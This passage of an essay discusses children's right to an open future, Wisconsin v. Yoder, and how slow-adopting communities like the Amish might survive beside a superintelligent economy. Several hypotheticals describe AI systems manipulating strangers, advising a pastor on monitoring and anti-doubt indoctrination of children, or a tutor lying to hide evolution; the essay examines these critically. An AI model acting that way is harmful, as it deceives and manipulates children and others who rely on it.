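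Parents who alter a child before birth create a further problem for Feinberg. He thought education should help a child find the life that best fits her "native endowment" and mature disposition. But if her parents designed that endowment to suit the life they had in mind, a good fit no longer shows that they respected her. Opponents of cloning and genetic selection often argue that these methods threaten a child's open future, but as Mianna Lotz observed in *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child’s Right to an Open Future*, people disagree about how they would do so.

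### The Amish and the last two years of school

The best-known court case about a slow upbringing concerned the Amish, Christian communities in North America that keep apart from the modern world and live mainly by farming. Three fathers in Wisconsin, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after the eighth grade, although the state required attendance until 16. A county court fined them $5 each. The fathers believed that high school would teach their children to value competition and worldly success, and would take them away from home at the age when they needed to learn farm work and prepare for baptism.

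In 1972 the United States Supreme Court ruled 6 to 1 for the parents, according to Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. It held that the state's interest in one or two more years of schooling did not outweigh the parents' freedom of religion. Wisconsin had argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life. The Court called this "highly speculative" and expected employers to welcome people who were reliable and used to hard work.

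The Court kept its ruling narrow. It would not have protected someone who rejected modern society for personal or philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did when he went to live alone at Walden Pond, and it doubted that many other religious groups could make as strong a case as the Amish. The ruling would therefore not help most slow adopters, such as a couple who refuse the new schooling because they distrust rapid change, since their reasons are closer to Thoreau's than to those of the Amish.

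The Court also relied on the small difference between the two kinds of schooling. Justice Byron White wrote that he would have seen the case differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, reports that Feinberg agreed with White, because two years made little difference to the child but might determine whether the sect survived. Bandman finds this hard to square with Feinberg's own warning that an education for only one way of life "forecloses irrevocably" the others.

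If a superintelligence lets the city twin learn in two years what used to take ten, she will be much further ahead of her sister at 16 than a Wisconsin high-school pupil was of an Amish one. *Yoder Revisited*, a law review note, argues that the decision is already obsolete and that the Supreme Court should overturn it. But a superintelligence could also teach the village twin, at 18 or at 40, everything she had missed, so lost schoolwork would matter less than it did in 1972. An upbringing that made her afraid to ask for lessons, or kept her from knowing they existed, would do her more harm than the lost schoolwork.

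Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. He wrote that "the future of the student, not the future of the parents," was in danger. A child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and Douglas thought the courts should ask any child mature enough to have a view. Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified that she shared her father's beliefs, so Douglas accepted the ruling in her case but not in the other two. According to *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)* (Morgan, 1986), Justice Potter Stewart answered that nothing in the record suggested the children disagreed with their parents.

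Courts should probably ask children what they want, but the answers may not reveal much. Bandman describes Martin, a 14-year-old with a cleft lip and palate, whose father believed in mental healing and refused to let surgeons operate. Martin agreed with his father. Children who have heard one view all their lives will often repeat it, so Martin's agreement is weak evidence of what he would think if he had heard others. If a 14-year-old in the city begs for a memory upgrade because everyone she knows has one, her request is weak evidence for the same reason.

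The philosopher Richard Arneson and the political scientist Ian Shapiro criticized the ruling in 1996, arguing that children have a claim to an education that enables them to examine their own values, and that parents hold their authority in trust for the child. The political theorist William Galston sided with the Amish. He thought a liberal state should protect many ways of life, including some that place little value on self-examination. But he insisted that people must really be able to leave, so a community could not hide other ways of life from its children. People must know about the alternatives, be able to assess them, be free from brainwashing, and be capable of taking part in life elsewhere.

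Some parents object to their children even being exposed to other ways of life. *Freedom of Religion and Children* (LaFollette, 1989) describes a lawsuit by Tennessee parents who wanted to keep their children away from school readers that conflicted with their religion. Courts have tended to answer that "mere" exposure leaves a child free to choose her own way of life. Stolzenberg replies in *He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out* that such families regard this freedom as the injury. She is right that the lessons are not neutral. If the village parents want a daughter who could never imagine leaving, any fair description of the city will defeat their purpose. But hiding the city is not neutral either, and because it is her life, the daughter has more to lose from a mistake than her parents do.

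### What an infant would want

A superintelligence might try to work out what the infant herself would want on reflection, rather than rely on her parents. Yudkowsky argued that this could go badly wrong because a six-month-old doesn't yet aim to become a human adult. That aim comes from her genes and her parents. A system that considered only her own wishes and gave her more knowledge and intelligence might turn her into a kind of super-infant, with immense abilities but no adult moral or social concerns. He suspected that most people would want to prevent this, even if it meant overruling her.

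In the debate about the North Sentinel islanders, however, one commenter guessed that a newborn's extrapolated volition would nearly always favour the most advanced life available, while an adult islander's rarely would. The adult also wouldn't want outsiders to take every child off the island. Studying the baby more closely can't show whether this guess about her is right, because the answer depends on the experiences the superintelligence imagines her having as she grows wiser. Someone would first have to choose which upbringing it imagines. She may end up wanting what the village twin wants if it imagines a childhood in the village, or what the city twin wants if it imagines one in the city.

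Yudkowsky suggested that humanity might agree on a range of acceptable starting points and require any mind outside that range to grow into it. A six-year-old would have to grow into an 18-year-old before deciding how to change further. He left open whether an adult could later choose to become six again. He imagined that people in the thirty-second century might find the requirement oppressive, and he was content for them to change it.

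His rule limits both fast and slow parents. It would stop parents from rebuilding a baby's mind so that she never became anything like a human adult. It would also stop a couple who loved having a small child from using an anti-ageing treatment to keep their son six years old for a century.

### Shlegeris on communities that seal themselves off

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described how parents might keep their children from ever encountering other ways of life. His scenario assumes that AI systems do roughly what people want, no one seizes power, and everyone has enough to live on. Governments keep rules much like today's, without forcing AI systems to show people opposing views or giving parents complete freedom to shut those views out. He thought three changes would then reinforce each other.

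The outside world would become more dangerous, and parents who feared it would often be right. AI could produce media that held people's attention better than anything on TikTok, and social movements could test provocative ideas much faster. Small groups now struggle to hold their members' interest because they have few talented writers, but AI would give them as much good writing as they wanted, so society might split into more factions. Swindlers study very rich people today because the effort can be profitable, and cheap AI labour would make it profitable to study and manipulate everyone. A stranger who flirted with you might be following a plan that had taken an AI the equivalent of years to prepare.

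Superintelligence would make it easy for parents to isolate their children from the outside world. Parents who want to do this today have to check every book and website, find like-minded families, and often accept worse teaching. AI could write them ten thousand novels that reflected their values and were as gripping as bestsellers. It could teach children advanced calculus but leave evolution out of their education, and it could read every message they sent. Isolated children would also be at less of a disadvantage, because they would no longer need qualifications and contacts to earn a living.

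Finally, cultures change partly because their leaders die and younger people with other ideas replace them. Long lives would end this turnover if, for example, the elders who set a church's rules in 2025 were still in charge in 3025. Shlegeris imagined a pastor who asks an AI what will happen to his congregation. The AI tells him that its members will lose their religion unless they use AI to defend it. When he asks for advice, it recommends filters, monitoring, and lessons that protect young people against doubt. Some families follow this advice, and in the year 3000 they are still homeschooling their children and teaching them that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

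His first step depends on who controls the AI. He had in mind many AI systems serving many people, including some who want to exploit strangers. A single benevolent superintelligence could refuse to help them and protect a child from manipulation without hiding other ways of life from her. Parents would then lose their best reason for isolating her. Some would still want to, because honest arguments also change people's minds, and the city could attract a bored teenager without manipulating her.

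The second step is harder to dispute, since a superintelligence could surely control everything a child saw if it agreed to. But its control would be limited if it refused to lie. An honest tutor could teach a girl for years without mentioning evolution, until she found a seashell in a mountain rock and asked how it got there. The tutor would have to tell her or admit that it was not allowed to, and even the admission would teach her that there was something to find out. To prevent this, her parents would need a tutor that lied, or they would have to keep her away from anything that might prompt such questions.

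Long lives would slow cultural change but might not stop it, because elders can change their minds too. If each elder had a 1% chance per decade of giving up a belief, about 37% would still hold it after a thousand years. With a 5% chance, fewer than 1% would. Shlegeris could reply that constant reinforcement from AI would make the chance much smaller, and that elders who lost their faith would leave, so those who remained in charge would be the least likely to change. A small core could probably last a very long time. But ambitious young people who knew they could leave would have a new reason to do so, because the elders would never retire.

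Many people Shlegeris knew expected such communities to dissolve, because they thought anyone who reflected carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. He thought they were wrongly assuming that everyone was like them. Many people will keep a belief central to their identity rather than follow the principle of believing whatever they would believe if they were better informed. A devout man who hears that a superintelligence considers his faith unfounded may look for an AI that disagrees.

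Shlegeris is probably right about many adults, and a man who has heard the objections to his faith has the right to keep it, however long he lives. But this doesn't justify isolating his children. They have not yet built their identities around the belief, and his right to ignore an argument doesn't entitle him to prevent them from ever hearing it.

A right to normalcy doesn't justify these communities, though some people would tolerate them on that basis, because life before a superintelligence was never so closed. A homeschooled child in 2025 could visit a library, talk to a neighbour and eventually leave home, and would sooner or later meet people who thought the Earth was billions of years old. A child whose AI filtered everything would have less freedom than her grandparents had.

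Fast communities could use the same methods. City parents could surround their daughter with stories in which everyone who refuses the memory upgrade is stupid or ill, and make sure she never meets a contented villager. She would know far more science than the homeschoolers' children but might be just as unable to imagine living differently.

### Australia's age limit for social media

Australia has tried to set a common pace for when children join social media. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. Parents cannot exempt their children. Like the American limits on phones in schools, the rule eases the pressure on families who would rather wait but worry that their children will be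 left out.

By mid-January 2026, companies had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and the total doesn't show how many stopped using social media. Some passed the age checks or moved to smaller apps. It will take longer to find out whether children sleep better or feel happier, and the number of closed accounts doesn't measure either.

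The age limit is fairly easy to defend because it only delays access. A girl who opens an account on her sixteenth birthday has missed little that she can't catch up on, although a lonely teenager who relied on friends online may lose a good deal in the meantime. The law also treats slow and fast families differently, because parents can still ask their children to wait until 18 but can't let a daughter they think is ready start at 14.

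### Rules for slow and fast parents

In an archipelago, the common authority could give every child some protection, whatever her community's pace. It could require everyone to learn a few facts, or guarantee each child a visit to a different kind of community. It could also set an age at which children may ask for any change open to adults, and ban irreversible changes to them before then. How well these rules work depends on what the parents want to do.

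| Rule | Parents withhold the cure for ageing | Parents hide the outside world | Parents enhance a child before birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of knowledge | She knows that she can ask for the cure later | She learns that other ways of life exist | She learns what her parents changed, but too late to prevent it |
| Guaranteed visit | She meets people who have taken it | She can check what her parents told her | She sees life without the enhancement, but may be unable to enjoy it |
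| Age of choice | She can still get nearly all the benefit | She may not know what to ask for | She can undo only what is reversible |
| Ban on irreversible changes | It makes little difference, since she can take the cure later | It helps only if isolation would permanently damage her judgement | It protects her, but may cost her benefits available only before birth |

Withholding the cure for ageing from a child does her little harm. In rich countries, a ten-year-old's yearly risk of death is already below the 0.07% that Bostrom assumed for a rejuvenated adult, so she has almost nothing to gain from the cure until her twenties. Letting her choose at 18 is early enough, provided that she has heard of the cure. But Feldman (2021), in *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, uses Feinberg's theory to argue that children may have a right to vaccination. That seems right even if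 one doubts the theory, since a child who dies of measles never reaches the age at which she could choose. The village may therefore teach its children to accept old age, but it should protect them from diseases that could kill them in childhood.

The age of choice would also matter less to people who live much longer. For someone who lives 1,400 years, the first 18 are about the same share of life as one year is for someone who lives to 80. A higher age might therefore suit the city, where a 25-year-old would still have nearly all of her life ahead of her. In the village, waiting until 25 would take up almost a third of a person's life. If the authority wants one age for everybody, it should probably choose a low one and require longer waiting periods for irreversible changes.

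A guaranteed minimum of knowledge matters most for children whose parents hide the outside world. Alexander's archipelago has a compulsory class about other communities, but the minimum could be smaller than that. A child could learn that other communities exist, roughly how people live there, that she may leave, and whom to ask for more. She could then ask about whatever else interested her, which would intrude less on her village than a full course written by outsiders.

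A visit would let each twin test what she had learned, but a short one could mislead her. In a week, the village twin would see the city's marvels but little of its pressure to keep up. The city twin might get bored in the village before she had made a friend. A stay of several months at about 16 would be fairer, with a guarantee that each twin could go home afterwards. A superintelligence could protect them from manipulation while they were away, but it could not promise their parents that the girls would come back unchanged.

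Enhancement before birth is the hardest case, because most of the rules take effect too late. A ban on irreversible changes would apply in time, but refusing a change can be irreversible too. Suppose the memory upgrade works only if a child receives it before birth. Her parents then close off a possible future whether they accept or decline. If the superintelligence could develop a version that worked at 18, they should wait for it. If it couldn't, they might ask which choice would leave her freer to live differently from them. A girl with a perfect memory might find it harder to forget a quarrel, but she could still settle in the village. She probably couldn't if her parents had made her crave novelty. This is a reason to be stricter about changes to what a child wants than about changes to what she can do. The two are hard to separate, though, because someone who remembers every book she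 reads may soon tire of a small library.

These arguments don't cover parents who choose among embryos instead of altering one. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that if they had chosen differently, a different child would have been born. The child they have cannot complain that they closed off her future, because she would not otherwise have existed. A rule against choosing an embryo because the child would love novelty would need another basis, such as a view about what kinds of lives parents should bring into the world.

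Under rules like these, slow and fast communities would both lose some of their children. Slow communities might lose more, because fast ones have more to attract a 16-year-old. White and Feinberg were willing to give up some of a child's schooling to help the Amish survive. That may be reasonable when the loss is small and she can make it up later, but a community's survival can't justify hiding the rest of the world from her. A community that could survive only by hiding it would depend on people who had never had the chance to choose that life. The Amish keep most of their children without isolating them nearly that much.

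## How communities that limit technology survive today

Some communities already change more slowly than the societies around them, and a few are growing fast. The Amish restrict cars, electricity and phones. Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, keep much of the surrounding culture out of their homes and schools. The people of North Sentinel Island have almost no contact with anyone else.

Communities that limit technology today are imperfect evidence, because none of them lives beside a superintelligence. An Amish farmer's neighbours get perhaps 2% richer in a year. A daughter who leaves the farm gains a car and a wider choice of jobs, but not another thousand years of life. Outsiders still want to buy what the Amish make. In one respect, a slow community under a superintelligence might have an easier time, because a benevolent superintelligence could guarantee it land and medical care,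 which nobody guarantees the Amish. Religion also gives the Amish and the Haredim a reason to stay together that a community would lack if its members shared only a caution about technology.

Communities that failed are also easy to overlook. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have only a handful.

### How an Amish district decides on a device

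The Amish make their rules in church districts, congregations of roughly 20 to 40 households. Each district has its own Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules on matters such as dress, machinery and leisure. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, the Old Order Amish, the conservative majority, forbid members to own cars, televisions or personal computers, or to take electricity from public power lines. Members affirm their district's rules before communion each spring and autumn.

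Much of the decision happens between those meetings. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes a slow process of trial and gossip. Someone starts using a device that the rules do not clearly cover, and the neighbours talk about it and look at what nearby districts allow. After months or years, the device becomes normal or the church asks its owner to give it up. A district may, for example, ban telephones in the home without specifying how far from the house a shared one must stand, which leaves room to experiment.

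Every baptised Amish man and woman has an equal vote, but accounts of the bishop's power differ. Nolt wrote in 2015 that a bishop cannot decide for the church and can only affect the pace of change. The Star's *What we can learn from the Amish about life without a mobile* (2025), which draws on an interview with Nolt, says the bishop has a veto. The difference may be small in practice. Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* explains that the bishop controls which questions come to a vote, so he can block a device by not putting it to a vote, at least until enough members press him.

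The Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to the community. Research by Jameson Wetmore, summarised on the university website Peaceful Societies, found that the Amish want tools that support their values and also like tools that set them apart from their neighbours. Buggies look much alike and all travel at 10 or 12 miles an hour, whereas a car lets its owner show off and drive away from everyone else. Carpenters run their machines on compressed air, and one minister remarked that nobody had yet worked out how to power a television that way. Many Amish people accept rides in cars, though they are not allowed to own them. Nolt explains that having to hire a driver keeps a person dependent on others, which is the purpose of the rule.

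The Amish also let others try new technology first. CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* describes the rest of America as an experiment that the Amish watch before they decide, and Amish districts watch each other in the same way. This is a working example of slow adopters learning from fast ones. The approach suits devices like the car, whose effects on family life became visible within a few decades.

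Amish rules on technology differ because no national body makes districts agree. By 2015 cell phones had been common around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least ten years, while the very strict Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York would not speak into any telephone and asked neighbours to call for them. Work also affects the rules, since a builder who travels to distant sites has more use for a phone than a farmer does. Scholars disagree on how many kinds of Amish there are. Petrovich's *More than Forty Affiliations?* identifies six major groups and a few outliers, while Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt counted forty or more.

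Amish people who dislike their church district's rules can sometimes move and start a new settlement. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the year to June 2026, and one of the usual reasons for founding one is to resolve a conflict over the church or its leaders. This resembles Nozick's framework, in which people can leave a community and start another, except that the Amish have to buy the land for a new settlement.

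### Phones and chatbots

Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones in the early 1900s. Gossip over the lines led to a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the households disconnected their phones together. Unlike the students who said they would pay for a joint exit from TikTok but never managed one, the Amish had a church that could decide for everyone and members who had promised to obey it. Families later put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes so they could make necessary calls without having a telephone in the house.

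Cell phones were harder to restrict. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites that had no landlines yet, and many districts might have accepted them as ordinary telephones. Then the phones gained cameras, text messages and the internet, which the Amish already associated with television. Some districts had members exchange their cell phones for a wireless box that connects to a cordless telephone and cannot send texts.

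Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes a similar device from a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. The "black-box phone" is a landline telephone attached to a box that connects to the cell network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A whole crew shares the phone and can hear every call, and it is deliberately awkward to carry. Crews can make the calls they need without the private messages their ministers feared, a compromise that a simple vote for or against cell phones could not have produced.

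Members do not always follow the rules. Ems often met people who owned cell phones that their churches forbade, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as room for personal judgement. That may be a fair reading of the minister's case, since he asked others to hold him to account. But Amish America's *Do Amish use telephones?* notes that wide use has led some churches to accept phones by default. Adoption can therefore spread from member to member even in a community organised to resist it.

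AI has begun to arrive in the same way. In *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), the journalist Erik German visits the Wengerds, an extended family in Holmes County, Ohio. Their church bans smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. One of them, a minister, had a chatbot help him write a Valentine to his wife. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how Lewis Wengerd, 21, had to research an excavating machine without a computer, so he called ChatGPT from his flip phone. A ban on smartphones doesn't stop people from using an AI they can reach by voice on a flip phone.

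Few Amish people have tried generative AI so far. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and that fewer than 10% of those have used it. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is at most about 2,000 people. Most of them seem to use it for business. Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* quotes an employer of about 30 people who says he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His cousin John, 19, likes having the chatbot only at work because he can't lie in bed asking it questions.

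### Births, departures and growth

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the Amish population at 421,200 in June 2026, including children. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as young adults. Hardly anyone joins from outside, and a demographic study cited by Amish America found only 154 converts in nearly a century.

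If couples in a community have *c* children on average, and a share *s* of those children stay, marry within the community and have families of the same size, each generation is *c* × *s* ÷ 2 times as large as the one before. With six children per couple and 85% staying, each generation is 6 × 0.85 ÷ 2 = 2.55 times as large. If only 30% stay, the multiple is 0.9 and the community shrinks.

| Children per couple | 85% stay | 60% stay | 30% stay | Share who must stay to prevent decline |
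|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.55 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.13 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 100% |

All of these inputs except the 85% are illustrative, though five or six children is realistic for an Amish family. Religion Watch's *Amish work ethic driving upward mobility?* reports an analysis of 37,000 households that found families of six to eight. After four generations (about a century), a community of 1,000 people would grow to about 42,000 at a multiplier of 2.55 and shrink to about 660 at 0.9.

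The formula fits the Amish record fairly well. If couples have five children, 85% of the children stay and generations are 25 years apart, the population should double about every 23 years. From 2017 to 2026 it grew by an average of 3.2% a year, a rate that doubles it in 22 years. It grew by only 2.5% in the latest year, which would double it in 28 years, but the count relies on almanacs, newsletters and local informants, and one year is too little to establish a slowdown.

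A slow village with two children per couple is in a much weaker position than the Amish. It shrinks if even one child leaves, so its way of life would have to keep attracting newcomers who grew up with faster change.

Stricter Amish churches appear to grow more easily than permissive ones. An older Washington Examiner report, *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, gives a departure rate below 6% for the more traditional families. The Swartzentruber Amish also have the most children. *Amish Population Pyramids*, by Colyer, Stein and colleagues, compares three groups in Holmes County using a 2010 directory. The strict Andy Weaver churches and the Old Order had the age structure of fast-growing populations, while the more permissive New Order had that of a population of constant size. A comparison of three groups in one county cannot show that relaxing the rules causes decline,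 since families that want fewer children may also prefer looser rules.

### From farms to workshops

Growth on this scale soon uses up the land. If each generation is 2.13 times as large as the last and each couple needs one farm, a couple's descendants would need about ten farms after three generations. Until the 1960s most Amish families farmed. According to Elizabethtown College's *Occupations*, fewer than 10% of households in some communities today earn their main income from farming.

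Many Amish people now own small businesses that make furniture, sheds and other wooden goods, usually with fewer than ten workers. Others build houses for outsiders, and in northern Indiana many work in factories that assemble recreational vehicles. This work has let the population keep growing, but it also makes Amish families depend on how fast other people do business, which farming to feed themselves would not. When a furniture maker named Daniel found that his customers had moved their orders online, he began using a service that turns emails into faxes. The service is slow, but it kept him in business without the internet at his desk.

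### Exemptions from the law

The Amish pay income, sales and property taxes, but most do not pay into Social Security, the American system of public pensions and disability insurance, because they regard it as insurance and believe the church should care for its own members. According to the Social Security Administration's *Are members of religious groups exempt from paying Social Security taxes?*, applicants for an exemption must give up all benefits and belong to a recognised religious sect that objects to such insurance. The sect must also have looked after its dependent members continuously since 31 December 1950, so a slow community founded today could not qualify.

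Congress granted this exemption, and the courts have refused to treat a wider one as a right. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Lee* (1982), an Amish carpenter who employed other Amish men owed more than $27,000 in payroll taxes. He paid $91 and sued for a refund. The Court accepted that paying the tax violated his faith but ruled against him, because taxation could not work if every denomination could refuse to fund whatever it opposed. The law then exempted only the self-employed. The exemption is now broader, though Amish America's *Do Amish pay taxes?* notes that unbaptised young people, firms with some non-Amish owners and employers of non-Amish workers must still pay.

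Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result in the carpenter's case but thought a wider exemption would cost very little, because the Amish had shown that they could look after their own and the government would save more in benefits than it lost in taxes. He also thought it relevant that they were few. They are still about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada, and at their recent growth rate they would take about 70 years to reach 1% of the present population.

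The Amish have gained other exemptions through the courts, as in the *Yoder* ruling on schooling, or through negotiation. Elizabethtown College's *Government* lists disputes over zoning, child labour, photo identification and the warning signs on buggies, and describes a national committee of Amish representatives who work with legislators. The Amish get on well with the state partly because they ask little of it.

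### The Haredim and the cost of growing

The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are growing even faster than the Amish. The Israel Democracy Institute, a research centre in Jerusalem, counted about 1.39 million of them in 2024, nearly 14% of Israelis, and put their growth at about 4% a year. At that rate they double every 18 years. They restrict technology collectively. Rabbis certify "kosher" phones that make calls but block the internet, and the phones have recognisable numbers, so a school can tell whether a family complies.

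In Israel, only a little over half of Haredi men had jobs in 2024, compared with nearly nine in ten other Jewish men, because many Haredi men study religious texts full time. These men live on their wives' wages, charity and public money. The Haredim can defend the public payments because governments often need their parties' votes, whereas the Amish mostly stay out of politics and refuse such payments.

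In 1948 Israel's first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, let about 400 religious students postpone military service. By 2024 about 63,000 such students were eligible for the draft but not serving. That June, with the country at war and the army short of soldiers, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state had no legal basis for exempting them from the draft. It also barred the state from funding religious schools for students who should have been serving.

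An exemption that the majority had barely noticed had grown to more than 150 times its original size. Communities that limit technology and survive by having many children may face this problem repeatedly, because their growth increases the burden their exemptions place on everyone else. The Amish have avoided it so far because they are few and mostly support themselves.

### Peoples who survive by being left alone

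The Sentinelese have a good reason to avoid visitors. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, took two Sentinelese adults and four children to Port Blair, the colonial capital of the Andaman Islands. They fell ill, the adults died, and Portman sent the children home with presents. People with no history of contact usually have little immunity to common diseases, so even a friendly visit can kill them.

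Indian patrols now keep most outsiders away from North Sentinel Island. In March 2025 an American landed on the beach and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. Police arrested him after he sailed away. The islanders drive off strangers with bows and arrows, but these would not stop a mining company. They keep their island because India has decided to leave it to them and because it contains little that outsiders badly want.

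Most other uncontacted peoples live in forests with timber and minerals that outsiders want. Survival International, which campaigns for tribal peoples, counted at least 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries in a report of October 2025. It warned that half could be wiped out within ten years unless governments and companies act, and named logging as the most widespread threat, followed by mining. The forecast comes from a campaign group and is hard to check, because nobody should contact these peoples to count them. But the danger of contact is well documented. After loggers and others reached the Nahua of Peru in the 1980s, disease killed around half of them.

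### What these communities depend on

| | Amish | Haredim in Israel | Sentinelese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livelihood | Farms, and sales and wages from outsiders | Wages, charity and public money | Hunting, fishing and gathering on their own island |
| Tolerance by the majority | Exemptions that legislators and courts can narrow | Political bargains, now in dispute | A ban on visitors |
| Outside services | Hospitals, hired drivers, makers of tools | Hospitals and most public services | None |
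| Defence | Armed forces in which the Amish refuse to serve | An army in which most Haredi men do not serve | Indian patrols |
| Cost of leaving | Family ties and, after baptism, shunning | Family ties and often a narrow education | No known way to leave |

All of these communities need outsiders to protect them. The Amish forbid even self-defence, so they can live as they do only in a country where others maintain the police and the army. Outsiders must also tolerate these communities for long periods, which is easiest when a community is small, supports itself financially or lives where nobody else wants to.

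Fewer of these communities rely on outside services, but the Amish rely on them heavily. An Amish family can live without mains electricity and still take a sick child to a hospital whose machines nobody in their district could build or repair. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* reports that some Pennsylvania communities worked with state health agencies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Limiting technology is much safer when people who have more of it are close enough to help in an emergency. The Sentinelese have no such help, and an infection that a clinic could treat might destroy them.

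### Contentment or a hard exit

The 85% of young Amish people who join the church may like the life, or they may find it too hard to leave. Most choose baptism between about 17 and 21. Before that, during rumspringa, teenagers are free of their parents' authority and not yet bound by church rules. One mother told The Star that when she confiscated her children's first phone, they bought another. Leaving before baptism breaks no vow, but people who leave afterward can be excommunicated and shunned, which Ems says can be devastating.

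Because the retention figure counts people who join, it mostly reflects decisions made before shunning applies. But leaving is hard even then. A 19-year-old with eight years of schooling would have to find work, housing and friends, and might see much less of her family. In *Religious rules as a means of strengthening family ties*, Choy (2020) uses an economic model and Amish data to argue that the church's punishments keep children from leaving, and that its rules explain both why the culture lasts and why its members' welfare stays low. He also finds that the children of richer parents are less likely to leave. That could mean that a comfortable Amish life is a happy one, or that heirs to a farm or workshop would give up more by leaving.

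The Amish move away from farming is some evidence that those who stay are content. A man who builds houses or assembles vehicles has a skill that outsiders will pay for, so he has less reason to stay out of fear of poverty. Yet the great majority of young people still join.

The argument that members stay because they are content is weaker for New York's Hasidim, who are Haredi Jews. In *The Right to Exit Religion*, Rothschild (2025) reads *Yoder* as recognising both a right to keep a religious community going and a right to leave one, and argues that for many Hasidim the right to leave is illusory in practice. The article examines Hasidic schools and custody disputes. A man who learned little English or mathematics will struggle to earn a living elsewhere, and a mother who wants to leave may fear losing her children.

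Making it easier to leave a community could show how many of its members stay because they are content. Suppose 60 of every 100 young people would stay even if leaving were easy, 25 stay only because leaving is too hard, and 15 already leave. If a superintelligence guaranteed every leaver a home, an education and regular visits with their family, retention would fall from 85% to 60%. With five children per couple, the community would still grow by half each generation.

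The Amish could therefore probably make leaving much easier than it is now without shrinking. A community with three children per couple would grow if 85% of them stayed, but would shrink by a tenth each generation if only 60% did, so its leaders would have a strong reason to keep leaving difficult.

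## Whether slow communities could survive beside a superintelligent economy

A community can keep nearly all its children and still fail for reasons it doesn't control. An Amish furniture maker sells to outsiders, works on land they may want, and relies on exemptions that their legislators and judges could withdraw. Suppose a superintelligence raised fast adopters' incomes by 30% a year, while incomes in the slow village beside them grew by 2%. No large country has sustained 30% growth for long, but an economy whose machines build more machines might. After 20 years, the fast adopters' incomes would be about 190 times as high as before, and the villagers' about 1.5 times.

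### Earning a living

A machine in the fast city can make 100 tables or 1,000 sacks of flour in a day. A carpenter in the village can make one table or two sacks. The city gives up ten sacks of flour for each table its machine makes, while the carpenter gives up only two. If the city buys her table for six sacks, she gets three times the flour she could have made herself, and the city keeps four sacks it would otherwise have given up. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in tables because she gives up less flour to make one than the city does. She can gain by specializing in tables and trading them, even though the machine makes both goods faster.

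Now suppose that engineers improve the machine until it can make 400 tables a day or, as before, 1,000 sacks of flour. The city now gives up only 2.5 sacks for each table it makes, so nobody there will give her more than that for one of hers. She still does slightly better by selling tables than by making flour, but if her family needs four sacks a day, she can no longer support them. Comparative advantage ensures that trade leaves her no worse off than working alone, but it doesn't ensure that either will give her enough to live on.

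*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* makes the same point with horses. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after the car arrived, but the world now has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe has 90% fewer.

The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful about human workers. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines a unit of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour, but she keeps her job because moving the AI from engineering to replace her would reduce the total value produced. This argument holds as long as the scarce resource is one only AI needs, such as chips. But people and computers both need energy and land, and Smith accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food. He therefore favours laws to stop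 data centres from using too much of either.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how scarce land could push wages down. He uses a standard model in which an economy's output is

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ

where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *W* is land, *A* is the level of technology, and the exponents add up to 1. An AI that can do any human job adds to *L*. If labour grows tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by about 60% when *a* is 0.6, which is roughly labour's share of income in the United States. If capital grows tenfold as well, land is the only thing holding output back. With *c* at 0.05, wages then fall by just 11%, and better technology could easily make up for that.

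Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years. But technology cannot improve forever, and people could keep adding AI workers until the wage barely covered the cost of running one, which may be less than the cost of feeding a human. He guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

He was writing about wages, not about whether people would starve. A village that owns good land has some protection against hunger. Its carpenter can still trade tables to her neighbours for flour at the old village price, whatever the city pays for tables. But she would have trouble buying anything the village can't make, such as medicine or steel. The villagers could afford those things only if somebody gave them an income from the fast economy, through either a tax or a share in its capital.

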